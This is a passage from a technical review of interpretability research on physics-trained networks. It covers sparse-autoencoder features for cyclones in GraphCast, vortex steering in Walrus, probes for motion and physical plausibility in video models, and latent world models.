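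The other SAEs also spread position over several features, but divided it differently. The leading feature's F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the next feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. In one SAE, the feature that best matched the storm's position was not the one that best matched its pressure structure. It is therefore misleading to speak of *the* cyclone feature in GraphCast. The information is there in every run, but how it divides into features depends partly on the SAE. A linear probe on all 512 numbers would avoid this problem, since it could combine whatever directions carry the information.

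The leading feature also worked better at some stages of a storm than at others. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the feature was weak and patchy while the storm was developing. Its F1 reached 0.846 on 1 September, when Dorian was at its height, then fell towards the end, although the cyclone was still there.

### The storm six hours ahead

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis at all 16 layers. At each layer, they took the feature that best matched the storm's present position and compared the same activations with the storm's position six hours later. The feature usually matched the present position at least as well as the later one in layers 1 to 7, but usually matched the later one better from layer 8 onwards. The match with pressure structure shifted in the same way from layer 9, while the match with intensity hardly changed.

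The result is more convincing because the selection favoured the storm's present position. If features in the later layers simply copied the wind and pressure in the input, they should have matched where the storm was rather than where it was going.

But there is a simpler explanation than a cyclone variable that moves with the storm. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, turned GraphCast's unfinished states into weather maps. For each layer i, they trained a linear translation into the form that the decoder expects:

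h_final ≈ Wᵢhᵢ + bᵢ

They then passed the result to GraphCast's own decoder. With all 16 layers left out, the squared error for most variables was 30–70% of the error from assuming the weather would not change. Each layer reduced the error further, with earlier layers correcting broad patterns and later ones adding detail. Two other weather models, Aurora and ArchesWeather, behaved similarly.

GraphCast's state therefore gradually changes from a description of the present weather into a forecast. As it changes, any feature that reflects wind and pressure would come to match the future storm, whether or not the network represents the storm as a unit.

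One of Beylich and colleagues' results also gives a reason for caution about inferring large-scale variables from large-scale patterns. When the 16 layers were left out, the mesh nodes could not exchange information, but the predicted changes still contained the long atmospheric waves that circle the globe, in roughly the right places. Each part of the network had computed its own piece of the waves from local conditions, much as cells in the Game of Life produce a moving spaceship by following local rules.

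### Sea ice, atmospheric rivers and blocking

GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, but MacMillan and Ouellette found one feature that tracks the extent of Arctic ice and another that tracks the extent of Antarctic ice. They suggest that the network infers the ice from its effects on the atmosphere, which would make the ice a hidden state variable rather than a summary. This is plausible because ice separates the air from warmer water and so affects how the temperature will change.

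The evidence is only a correlation, as the researchers point out, and a feature could track sea ice without representing it. The network's input includes latitude, time of year, incoming sunlight and air temperature. Because ice advances and retreats at about the same time each year, a feature for cold polar seas in late winter would follow it closely. A better test would be whether the features are weaker in years with unusually little ice for the season.

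Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moving water vapour that bring much of the rain on the US west coast. MacMillan and Ouellette found features for these too, but a single number from the activations reached an F1 of 0.30, better than one of their SAEs. They think this is because atmospheric rivers are closely related to the amount of vapour in the air, which the network receives as input. However, one feature followed the transport of vapour, which depends on wind as well as moisture, rather than just humidity. Liu and colleagues report that a later study, *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), found features that track a river's intensity and persist across layers.

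MacMillan and Ouellette found no feature that matched atmospheric blocking, in which a large area of high pressure stays almost still for days and diverts passing storms. No feature in any of their SAEs had an F1 above 0.1. GraphCast may have no variable for blocking. Its input covers only six hours, too short to show how long an area of high pressure has been in place, and predicting the next six hours may not require that information.

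The SAEs could also have missed it. Cheon compared an ordinary SAE with one in which each feature has its own learned response curve. The second type found a feature in SONNY that was most active over western Europe on 27 June 2019, at the peak of a heatwave under a blocking high. The ordinary SAE's closest match was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. However, this evidence comes mainly from one heatwave, and the ordinary SAE was a weak baseline because almost half of its features were never active.

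Adding the heatwave feature's direction to SONNY's activations warmed the forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 degrees on average, in almost exact proportion to the amount added. Cheon made the change in the last full-width block of the network, where little processing remains. One would expect a proportional response if the direction fed almost directly into the predicted temperature, so the result is weak evidence that SONNY uses a heatwave variable to work out the weather.

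### Features tied to the mesh

Some of GraphCast's features have no meteorological meaning. MacMillan and Ouellette found several that trace the model's mesh, probably because only some nodes have long edges. Gu and Last (2026) confirmed in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* that some features trace the mesh. They rotated the world's weather to different longitudes, and six features stayed at the same nodes instead of moving with the weather.

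Setting one feature tied to the mesh to zero raised the global error in a standard pressure measure by 19% at 48 hours. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but was not tied to the mesh made almost no difference. Gu and Last conclude that a feature can matter to the forecast without corresponding to anything a meteorologist would recognise.

This is probably right, but the test may exaggerate how much the network relies on the feature. If a feature is always active at the same nodes, setting it to zero gives later layers inputs that they never received in training. Replacing the feature with its average value at each node would show how much the forecast depends on changes in the feature. Other mesh features had smaller effects, and removing one of them barely changed the effect Gu and Last got by strengthening a feature for rotation.

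### Making storms stronger and weaker

To test whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its strength by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Larger factors produced faster winds and lower pressure at the centre, and smaller ones produced a weaker storm. Ida kept roughly the same path and died away over land at every setting except the highest, which led to a runaway storm.

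They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Around the centre of a cyclone, wind and pressure should approximately satisfy

g dZ/dr = v²/r + fv

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, v is the speed of the wind around it, g is gravity and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. At 50 km from the centre, with f at 0.00007 per second, a wind of 40 metres per second requires the surface to rise by about 3.5 metres per kilometre outwards. A wind of 44 requires about 4.3. A 10% faster wind therefore needs a slope about 20% steeper, and increasing both by the same percentage would break the balance. For moderate changes to the feature, GraphCast's storms kept to it.

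The feature could be a true cyclone variable that controls wind and pressure together, or later layers could be correcting a cruder change, which MacMillan and Ouellette call self-repair. Beylich and colleagues found that smaller weather patterns move closer to a related balance between wind and pressure as they pass through the layers, which gives some support to the second explanation.

Gu and Last tested different features in the same SAE. One is most active where air is rising strongly, as it does in the thunderstorms of a cyclone, and the other where vorticity near the surface is high. They changed each feature's strength a to

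a′ = a + (α − 1) max(a − a₀, 0)

where a₀ is its usual strength at that place and time of year without a storm. If a is 5 and a₀ is 1, setting α to 0 returns the feature to 1, and setting α to 2 raises it to 9.

In seven cyclones that had intensified rapidly, returning the features to their storm-free levels reduced the predicted fall in pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) for rising air and 3.0 hPa for vorticity. Doing the same to control features changed it by less than 0.1 hPa. Neither feature seems to account for the whole process, because real storms of this kind deepen by tens of hectopascals, although those in GraphCast's training data are much shallower.

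The controls are weaker than they seem. Gu and Last chose control features that were active about as often over the whole globe as the features for rising air, but inside the storms the control features were only about 2% as active. Scaling a barely active feature changes very little. Random changes of equal size inside the storm would be a stricter control, but Gu and Last ran these only for a group of three features, not for the single features behind the main result.

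Strengthening the features made the predicted storms deeper, which often improved the forecasts because GraphCast tends to underestimate rapid intensification. The feature for rising air reduced the error by a median of 51% across the seven storms, but only when Gu and Last chose the best α for each storm in hindsight. When they chose α from the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unaltered forecasts. The vorticity feature reduced it to 2.5 hPa, but a simple statistical correction reduced it to 2.3 hPa. The effects also varied between storms. Tripling the excess activity of the feature for rising air reduced the error for Hurricane Michael from 6.4 to 1.6 hPa, but hardly affected the forecast for Hurricane Patricia.

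In the forecast of Ida, doubling groups of these features also raised the activity of the cyclone feature by up to 65%. The changes probably produced a stronger storm, which GraphCast then received as input at the next step. All of the features come from layer 8, so the increase need not mean that one drives another inside the network.

### Vortices in a general physics model

Walrus is a large transformer that, like the weather model GraphCast, receives grids of values and predicts how they will change. It was trained on simulations of fluids, exploding stars, sound waves and chemical reactions, rather than on the atmosphere alone. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in Walrus's activations that represents a vortex.

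They used simulations of shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other. Depending on the conditions, the boundary either stays smooth or rolls up into vortices. They recorded activations from the last block before the decoder and calculated

Δᵢ = μᵢ − νᵢ

at each position i, where μᵢ is the average for simulations with vortices and νᵢ is the average for simulations without them. They then added a multiple of Δ to the activations throughout a new simulation, and rescaled the result to keep its overall size the same.

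Subtracting the direction gradually removed the vortices from a flow that would have had them. An edit that merely suppressed the predicted changes could have the same effect, because Walrus predicts changes and the flow starts out smooth. Fear and colleagues therefore also added the direction to a flow that would have stayed smooth. Small amounts produced slight rotation, and larger amounts produced well-formed vortices. The same method gave a direction for diffusion, which blurred or sharpened the boundary between the fluids, and another for speed, which made vortices form earlier or later.

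Δ has separate numbers for every position, so it can store where vortices usually appear as well as what they are. One result suggests that it does, because subtracting Δ swapped areas of low and high pressure, whereas weakening the vortices should have made the pressure more even. When Fear and colleagues averaged Δ over all positions, the swap no longer occurred, but adding the averaged version produced smaller and less well-formed vortices, even at a higher strength.

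The averaged direction also worked in other physical systems. In a fluid heated from below, it made convection start earlier and grow larger. In a simulation of colliding gases, it added rotation along the shock fronts, where real vortices would be expected. Most surprisingly, it also worked in a chemical reaction with no flowing fluid, where it turned the small travelling patterns that the chemicals' concentrations normally formed into spirals. Walrus therefore seems to encode rotation in some way that doesn't depend on particular physical quantities such as wind or pressure.

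Fear and colleagues are unsure what the induced vortices are. Walrus might be adding a realistic disturbance and then simulating its consequences correctly. It might be following altered but consistent laws, or just making the output look more like a vortex. When a flow was already close to forming vortices, a small push was enough and the other physical fields looked reasonable. When a flow was far from forming them, only a strong push worked, if any did, and it badly distorted the pressure and velocity.

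The location of the edit makes the cosmetic explanation harder to rule out. The edit comes after the last block, where only the decoder remains, so it can affect later steps only through the grid values that Walrus feeds back in. Fear and colleagues applied the edit at every step, which could keep redrawing a vortex that would otherwise fade. If they stopped after a few steps and the vortex continued to turn and drift as a real one would, that would at least show that the edit had created a state that Walrus can simulate.

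### Summaries or correlates of local weather

GraphCast's forecasts appear to depend on some of the features that researchers have found in it, but the best causal evidence is for the features least like whole storms, such as vorticity. Vorticity is a simple function of neighbouring winds, and any program that simulates moving air has to account for rotation in some way. A vorticity feature is therefore closer to a count of live neighbours in a network trained on the Game of Life than to a feature for a glider.

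The cyclone feature is a better candidate for a summary, but the evidence that the network uses it is weaker. MacMillan and Ouellette showed that scaling it strengthens or weakens storms realistically, which scaling a mere by-product of the forecast would not do. But the feature's direction may overlap with the network's encodings of wind and pressure, and changing those would also change the storm. To test this, researchers could fit linear probes for local wind, pressure and vorticity at layer 8, remove the probes' directions from the feature's direction, and steer with the remainder. If storms still responded, the network would be using something about cyclones beyond these local values. Halving the feature also left a storm in place, so researchers could remove all the features that Liu and colleagues linked to a storm's position and see how the storm changes.

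Even a successful test would not reveal a single variable for each storm. The SAE feature has a separate value at each mesh node, and a large cyclone activates it at many nodes at once. No one has yet found anything in GraphCast that groups these nodes into one storm, or that gives the storm one position and one strength. The network seems to encode something like "this place is inside a cyclone", which goes beyond a list of winds and pressures but doesn't identify individual objects as the Life scientists' catalogue does.

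A reporter could read such a feature whether or not the forecast depends on it. But if the forecast doesn't depend on it, training does not directly keep it accurate, and the leading feature already fits young and dying storms poorly. This hardly matters for cyclones, because meteorologists can define a storm in terms of wind and pressure and run a tracking program on the forecast. It does matter for the Life predictor, because a definition of that kind becomes too long for large enough objects.

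## Objects and motion in networks trained on video

Unlike a grid of weather data, which contains physical quantities, a video contains only colours. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, none of which on its own represents a ball or the direction it is rolling. The ball's position and motion can be summary variables or hidden state variables, depending on whether the ball is in view, so video networks can provide both kinds of evidence. However, some of these networks learn from targets that are higher-level than pixels.

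### What the networks learn to predict

Most recent video networks are transformers that divide a clip into patches. If each patch is two frames deep and 16 pixels wide and high, a 16-frame clip of that size has 1,568 patches with 1,536 colour values each.

*VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) hid most of the patches in each video and trained a network to fill in the missing pixels. The loss is the average squared difference between the true and predicted values, so the task is clearly low-level prediction. Neighbouring frames look so alike that a network could fill a gap by copying the same spot from the next frame, so VideoMAE hides the same spots in every frame. *MAE-DFER* (2023), which adapts the method to facial expressions, gives the hidden share as 90%, leaving about 20 of the 196 spots visible.

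V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, also fills in hidden regions, but it predicts encodings of them instead of pixels. An encoder turns the original video into lists of numbers, and a predictor estimates the lists for the hidden regions from the visible ones. The two learn together, so the encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of individual leaves. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a middle way between predicting pixels and building in a description of objects by hand. V-JEPA doesn't do low-level prediction in the strict sense, because the encodings it predicts are learned during training.

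Diffusion networks learn to remove noise. In a common version, training mixes each value z from the video with random noise ε:

x = (1 − σ)z + σε

The network receives the noisy value x and estimates the noise, or an equivalent quantity. If the clean value z is 0.8, the noise ε is −0.4 and the noise level σ is 0.5, the network receives 0.2, and a correct estimate of the noise is enough to recover 0.8. To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. Most video generators do this on a compressed version of the video. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) studies three generators in which a separate network first shrinks 81 frames to 21, each an eighth as wide and high. The target is still fine-grained, but it consists of compressed values instead of pixels.

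### Depth and foreground in an image generator

Researchers found object-like variables in image generators before they studied video. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) examined Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained without depth measurements. They trained linear probes to predict which pixels belonged to the main foreground object and how far away each part of the scene was. Generated images have no correct labels to compare against, so the researchers used labels from two other networks, which estimated both from the finished images.

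| Activations | Foreground (F1) | Depth (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, step 5 of 15 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Generator, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Compression network, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Compression network, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained generator, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The foreground object was readable within a few steps, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. A standard object detector also failed on these early pictures, but it had been trained on clean pictures, so that comparison is less informative.

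Chen and colleagues then kept the prompt and starting noise the same but adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output showed the object in a different place, 90 to 120 pixels away in each direction. In the new images, the object's outline matched the requested one with a median F1 of 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46. Editing the depth map also changed the apparent depth of the finished scene.

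Depth is a hidden state variable because a flat picture does not fully determine it. The foreground region is a summary of pixels in a finished picture, but during generation researchers can read and edit it before those pixels exist. This is some of the best early evidence that a network trained on fine detail can use a larger-scale variable to produce that detail.

### Tests with impossible events

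Psychologists study what infants expect by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. Garrido and colleagues ran a similar test on V-JEPA, using pairs of videos that differ in one event. In one video, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and in the other it never reappears. They defined surprise as the average distance between the predicted and actual encodings:

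surprise = average |P(E(past)) − E(future)|

where E is the encoder and P the predictor. Suppose the predicted encoding is (0.8, 0.1). If the ball reappears and the actual encoding is (0.7, 0.2), the surprise is 0.1. If the ball is missing and the encoding is (0.1, 0.6), the surprise is 0.6, so the test correctly picks out the second video as impossible.

V-JEPA passed this test on 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of computer-generated videos, and on 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel, two other sets. VideoMAEv2, a later version of VideoMAE, did only slightly better than untrained networks when the researchers measured its surprise in pixels. These are best-case figures for every model, because the researchers chose the length of preceding video that gave the highest score for each type of event.

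V-JEPA also did better on some tests than on others. Training raised a smaller version's accuracy on disappearing objects in IntPhys from 51.4% to 85.7%. It made no significant difference on GRASP's tests of collisions, solidity and constant colour, or on InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the frame rate was too low to capture precise interactions between objects.

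V-JEPA must carry some information about a hidden ball to predict that it will reappear. But the test measures only the network's predictions, so a simulator that tracked only low-level details could also pass.

### A sharp change a third of the way through

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations in each layer of the V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 encoders over all patches, then trained linear probes on these averages to tell IntPhys's possible videos from its impossible ones. In three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the early layers and jumped to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output.

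The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not show it reliably. A network trained on pixels can therefore encode whether an event is possible even if its pixel errors hardly reflect the difference. This makes sense if most of its pixel error comes from textures and edges.

To study motion, Joseph and colleagues made 392 short videos of a ball rolling in a straight line, seen from above, with one video for each combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Another 280 videos showed a ball accelerating from rest. Linear probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from one-third of the way through the network.

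A possible reason is that a faster ball changes more pixels between frames whichever way it moves, so a network can estimate speed by adding up local changes. To find the direction, it has to work out which coloured region moved where. At the one-third point, the direction began to be readable from single patches. A probe trained on one half of the frame also began to work on the other half, so the encoding no longer depended on where the ball was.

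Joseph and colleagues found no such jump when they probed for the number of objects in a scene or the category of a photograph. They did find one for detecting shuffled video frames, a task that also requires combining information over time.

### Direction spread over dozens of dimensions

An angle needs at least two numbers to encode it smoothly, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction. The sine and cosine of the angle would be enough. V-JEPA 2 uses far more. At the end of the zone where direction appears, many neurons roughly follow

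activation ≈ b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ

where θ is the direction of motion. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and together their preferred directions cover the full circle. Neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys encode motion in a similar way.

To measure how widely the information was spread, Joseph and colleagues repeatedly probed for it and deleted the features they found, much as Jiang did with nested brackets. They had to remove roughly 40–50 features before the direction of motion became hard to read, and up to 80 near the output. Possible events became hard to tell from impossible ones after about 20 features were removed.

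Editing the encoding also required a broad change to the activations. The researchers took videos of balls moving in eight directions, edited the activations to make all the balls appear to move at 90°, and checked the result with a separate probe trained on other videos. Before the edit, this probe's readings were 82.9° from the target on average. Editing along the directions of one to five probes left an error of more than 50°, while using 20 probes reduced it to 11.9°.

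This shows that the edit changed the encoding of direction, not just the numbers the first probes read. It does not show that V-JEPA 2 uses direction to make predictions, because the effect was measured with another probe. Researchers could test this by giving the edited activations to V-JEPA 2's predictor and checking whether the predicted encodings match those of a ball moving in the new direction.

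### One physics engine or separate encodings

The physics engine in a video game stores each object's position and velocity and updates them with general rules. The program uses the same stored values for every calculation about motion. Some cognitive scientists think people understand everyday physics in a similar way, while others think people rely on separate rules of thumb for different situations.

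Joseph and colleagues measured how much V-JEPA 2's encoding of direction overlaps with its encoding of whether an event is possible. The two might be expected to overlap if the network worked like a physics engine. In a space of d dimensions, a random set of k dimensions captures on average k/d of any given vector. At layer 8, the encoding of direction took up 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance was 13.3%. The measured overlap was 12.9%, about what chance would produce. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network has separate encodings for separate tasks and no compact, reusable physical state.

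The overlap result alone is weak support for this conclusion. A system can calculate one variable from another and store the result separately, just as a speed camera measures a car's speed and then switches on a warning light. The events in IntPhys are also a poor test of whether the network reuses direction. A ball can't vanish whichever way it was rolling, so knowing its direction does little to help determine whether the video is possible.

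Another of their experiments provides better evidence. Patches in a transformer exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches, only in the layers around the one-third point:

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Photograph category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Between nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
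| Between patches close in both space and time | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking attention to nearby moments reduced the network's accuracy at judging whether events were possible almost to chance, but left the direction of motion fairly readable. Blocking attention to patches that were close in both time and space nearly destroyed the encoding of direction, yet the network retained some ability to recognise impossible events. That would be surprising if the judgement depended mainly on the encoded direction. However, blocking attention also removes a lot of other information, so a cleaner test would delete only the encoding of direction and then measure the judgement again.

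### Motion encoded at the object

A network's judgement about a whole video is weak evidence that it tracks separate objects. Kneifl and colleagues came closer to testing this with three open video generators: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They made 200 videos of a rolling ball, 200 of two colliding balls and 200 of a ball flying through the air. They then added noise to the videos and recorded the generators' activations as the generators removed it. The strength of gravity varied across the flying-ball videos and can't be determined from a single frame.

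They trained linear probes on the average of all the patches and on the average of just the patches around the ball, which made up 1–2% of the total. They also probed the generators' input at the ball. The results for gravity, with noise and signal equally strong, were:

| Generator | Whole frame (R²) | At the ball (R²) | Input at the ball (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
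| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Gravity could be predicted even from a single time slice of the activations at the ball's position, with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81. The same slice of the clean compressed video gave only 0.07 to 0.12. The generators had evidently combined information from several frames and stored the result in the activations at the ball's position.

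In the collision videos, probes on Wan and CogVideoX could read each ball's speed from its own patches with an R² of 0.95. The same probes worked on scenes with five balls after the researchers used ten new videos to adjust the probes' scale and offset. Probes trained on a rolling ball also worked on a rolling drinks can after a similar adjustment. This suggests that these two generators represent motion as a property of particular objects. Probes on Open-Sora transferred much less well.

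Direction may have been easier to read at the ball partly because of how the researchers selected patches. They followed the ball's true path, and a patch's activations can reflect the patch's position in the frame, so the selection itself could reveal how the ball moved. To check, they also probed patches along a mirror image of the path. These contained some information about direction, but much less than the patches at the ball. They ran this check at the moderate noise level used for the table, so it gives less support to their most striking result, that direction was readable even when the noise was 100 times as strong as the signal.

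### Reversing the ball

Kneifl and colleagues also tried to change the direction of a rolling ball. They chose 52 starting noises from which each generator produced a ball rolling left, and pushed the activations towards the probe's "right" direction during the first quarter of the denoising steps. The ball then rolled right in 45% of the videos from Wan, 35% from CogVideoX and 31% from Open-Sora. Asking in the text prompt for a ball that rolls right worked in 30%, about 2% and 4% of cases, respectively. Pushing the activations the opposite way never made the ball roll right.

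The specific effect is good evidence that the generators use something in the edited activations to determine how the ball moves. But the edit has a separate list of numbers for every patch at every moment, so it could specify that the ball should be near the left edge early on and near the right edge later, without using any general variable for direction. The same question arose with the vortex edit for Walrus. An averaged version of that edit still had some effect, but averaged directions did not work here. One test would be to apply the same edit to a ball that starts near the top of the frame. If the ball still rolled right from its new position, the edit would be less likely to contain a fixed path.

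The edits also did some damage. After the opposite push, which should have kept the balls rolling left, the researchers could classify the motion as leftward in only 77%, 50% and 33% of the videos. They could not steer any variable other than direction.

### Information that was already in the input

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tested whether smaller versions of such generators encode whether an event is possible. They ran generation backwards, from a real video to noise, and probed the activations along the way. In a small version of Wan, linear probes classified single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel with 81% accuracy on average, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed videos that the generators receive performed at chance. They concluded that the signal was absent from the input and arose inside the network.

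A network can't create information about a video that its input lacks. If a layer's activations a depend only on the input x and random noise, then for any variable y

I(y, a) ≤ I(y, x)

where I is mutual information. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, used this fact to re-examine the result. Linear probes on Wan's compressed videos again picked the impossible video in only 50–54% of IntPhys pairs. Ghorbani then calculated how much each value changed from one frame to the next, ignored the sign, and gave the results to a linear probe. Accuracy rose to 78%, and to 80% when the probe also received the original values.

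The information was therefore already in the input, but a weighted sum could not extract it. The generator makes it easier to extract, and this fits the stricter sense of encoding, which requires usable information. Ghorbani's best probe reached only 62% on single videos, which are harder to classify than pairs.

If, as Ghorbani's result suggests, the size of frame-to-frame changes is enough to identify most impossible videos in IntPhys, a probe may succeed by detecting an abrupt change, without any information about objects. The same concern applies to Joseph and colleagues' probes that distinguish possible from impossible events, but not to their measurements of direction.

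Esmati and colleagues also added random noise to each layer of Wan while it generated videos. Their probes' plausibility scores were lowest when the noise was in the early layers, but impossible events were easiest to detect in later layers. Noise in the early layers disturbs everything the later layers compute, so the low scores don't necessarily show that the early layers contain the important physical variables.

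Ghorbani's main experiments used networks that generate a moving human figure from a sentence. At first, linear probes on the activations seemed to predict the figure's balance better than the network's unfinished estimate of the motion did. But when Ghorbani gave both readouts the same flexibility and tuning, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01 in R² or a similar score. The clearest exception was how fast a jumping figure would fall. Early in generation, adding the activations raised R² for this from 0.35 to 0.43 in one network, but the gain mostly disappeared as the motion took shape.

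### Videos that break the laws of physics

A video generator can encode speed and gravity and still produce videos of physically impossible motion. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied diffusion networks on simple simulated mechanics. According to a summary by Esmati and colleagues, larger networks still failed to extrapolate to motion outside their training data and instead imitated the nearest training example.

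Newer generators have similar weaknesses. Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Apple-π*, compared videos that involve a single physical law with videos in which one law's outcome sets up the next, as when a falling object lands and starts to slide. The generators generally did worse with several laws than with one, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. Kneifl and colleagues report that, overall, videos in other recent tests also look realistic but fail closer inspection. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that generators learn patterns that correlate with physical behaviour, such as objects falling downwards, without enforcing the laws themselves.

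The human figures in Ghorbani's study followed some physical constraints more closely than others. When prompted to generate jumps, one network produced figures that accelerated downward at a median of 9.5 to 9.8 metres per second squared, close to the correct 9.81. But with ordinary captions, figures floated above the ground in about 4% of frames, compared with 0.09% in recordings of real people. Some of them floated because the caption called for an object the network could not generate, such as a balance beam for the person to walk on.

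These failures do not show that the internal variables are missing. Kneifl and colleagues' probes read states, such as a ball's speed, and a network can encode a state accurately without having a general rule for how it changes. Generators also learn to produce videos that resemble their training data, which may include cartoons and special effects. But the failures count against the idea that a network has learned mechanics if probes can read an object's speed or direction from it, much as predicting orbits accurately did not mean a transformer had learned Newton's law.

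### When prediction error is a poor measure of surprise

V-JEPA's 98% score on IntPhys depends on the assumption that a larger prediction error indicates an impossible event. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested this assumption on V-JEPA 2 with simulated videos of a ball falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. In both settings, the ball stopped at the platform's height in some videos and kept falling in others, so each motion was possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

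| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The average error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not stopping was possible. Both endings in each pair followed the same opening frames, so V-JEPA 2 made the same prediction for both and only the outcome differed. One explanation is that the network predicts that a falling ball will keep falling, largely regardless of what is below it. This would fit Garrido and colleagues' finding that training the earlier V-JEPA did not significantly improve its results on solidity.

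Comparing two versions of one scene is also easier than judging a single video. Hristov and colleagues chose a prediction-error threshold using one set of scenes and applied it to another. With possible and impossible videos weighted equally, the threshold's accuracy was 53.9%. It marked about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every video of a ball landing normally on the platform. A SmartVault alarm that relied on prediction error alone could also flag normal events.

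Other changes affected the error for reasons unrelated to physical laws. In another set of videos, repeating a single frame usually produced a higher error than real motion, and shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

Hristov and colleagues also trained linear probes on IntPhys2, a newer and more complex set of possible and impossible events. On unseen scenes, the probes' accuracy was 58% for V-JEPA 2 and 49% for VideoMAEv2. The V-JEPA 2 result is far below the 85–95% that Joseph and colleagues found for that model on the original IntPhys. The encoding of impossible events seems much weaker in complicated scenes, or seems to depend partly on features found only in the simpler videos.

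### Objects without a list of objects

A ball's speed and direction are better examples of summary variables than most of those found in GraphCast. They combine information from pixels in several frames, and in Wan and CogVideoX they are tied to the patches of a particular ball. A video generator needs some information about motion to remove noise consistently across frames, but it could in principle use many local matches between patches, without a single variable for the motion of the whole ball.

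The researchers supplied the ball's position, however, so their probes did not need to locate it or identify its patches. A network with separate object variables should keep two similar balls distinct when they pass behind the same screen. Researchers could give the balls different speeds, probe the activations while both are hidden, and then swap the two encoded speeds. If the network then predicted that each ball would reappear when the other should have, with its own colour unchanged, it would be using motion variables tied to individual objects even while they were hidden.

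## How training targets and prediction horizons decide which variables form

The networks in the earlier experiments differ in data, design and training targets, so comparing them cannot show why one forms a variable and another doesn't. A fairer test is to train several copies of one network and vary only one choice, such as what the network predicts or how far ahead. Many experiments of this kind use latent world models, which encode each observation and predict how the encoding will change.

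### Predicting in an encoded space

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a simple latent world model with two parts. An encoder E turns a video frame o into a list of 192 numbers, z. A transition function F predicts the next list from the current one and the action a, such as a movement of a robot arm:

zₜ = E(oₜ)
ẑₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ)

(In most of their experiments F also receives the two previous lists.) The loss compares the prediction with the encoding of the frame that actually follows:

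loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × spread penalty

If the prediction is (0.5, 0.2) and the actual encoding is (0.6, 0.4), the first term is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If this were the only term, the encoder could reduce it to zero by turning every frame into the same list, because the prediction would then always be right. This failure is called collapse. The spread penalty, weighted by λ, prevents it by pushing the encodings towards a bell-shaped distribution in every direction.

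The targets are learned, as in V-JEPA, so this is not strictly low-level prediction. One experiment below includes a version that predicts pixels.

### Hidden physics in PokeWorld

Tan and colleagues named their simulation of a robot finger PokeWorld. Each episode has an object with a new mass m, drag γ and stiffness k. The object's velocity v follows

m dv/dt = k d^1.5 − γmv + wall forces

where d is the depth to which the finger presses into the object. Each property leaves a different trace. Drag slows a gliding object at a rate that does not depend on its mass, and mass determines how much a push changes its speed. Stiffness determines how high and how long the peak in contact force is, but hardly changes the object's motion.

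Every version of the network received images and predicted the encodings of future frames. The versions differed in whether they also received the finger's own position and velocity and its touch readings, and in whether they had to predict these. These are the R² values for linear probes on stretches of 16 steps that included contact, with the separate network trained directly on all the sensor readings as a reference:

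| Inputs | Predicted besides image encodings | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger, touch | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Finger | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, finger, touch | Finger, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Reference network | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

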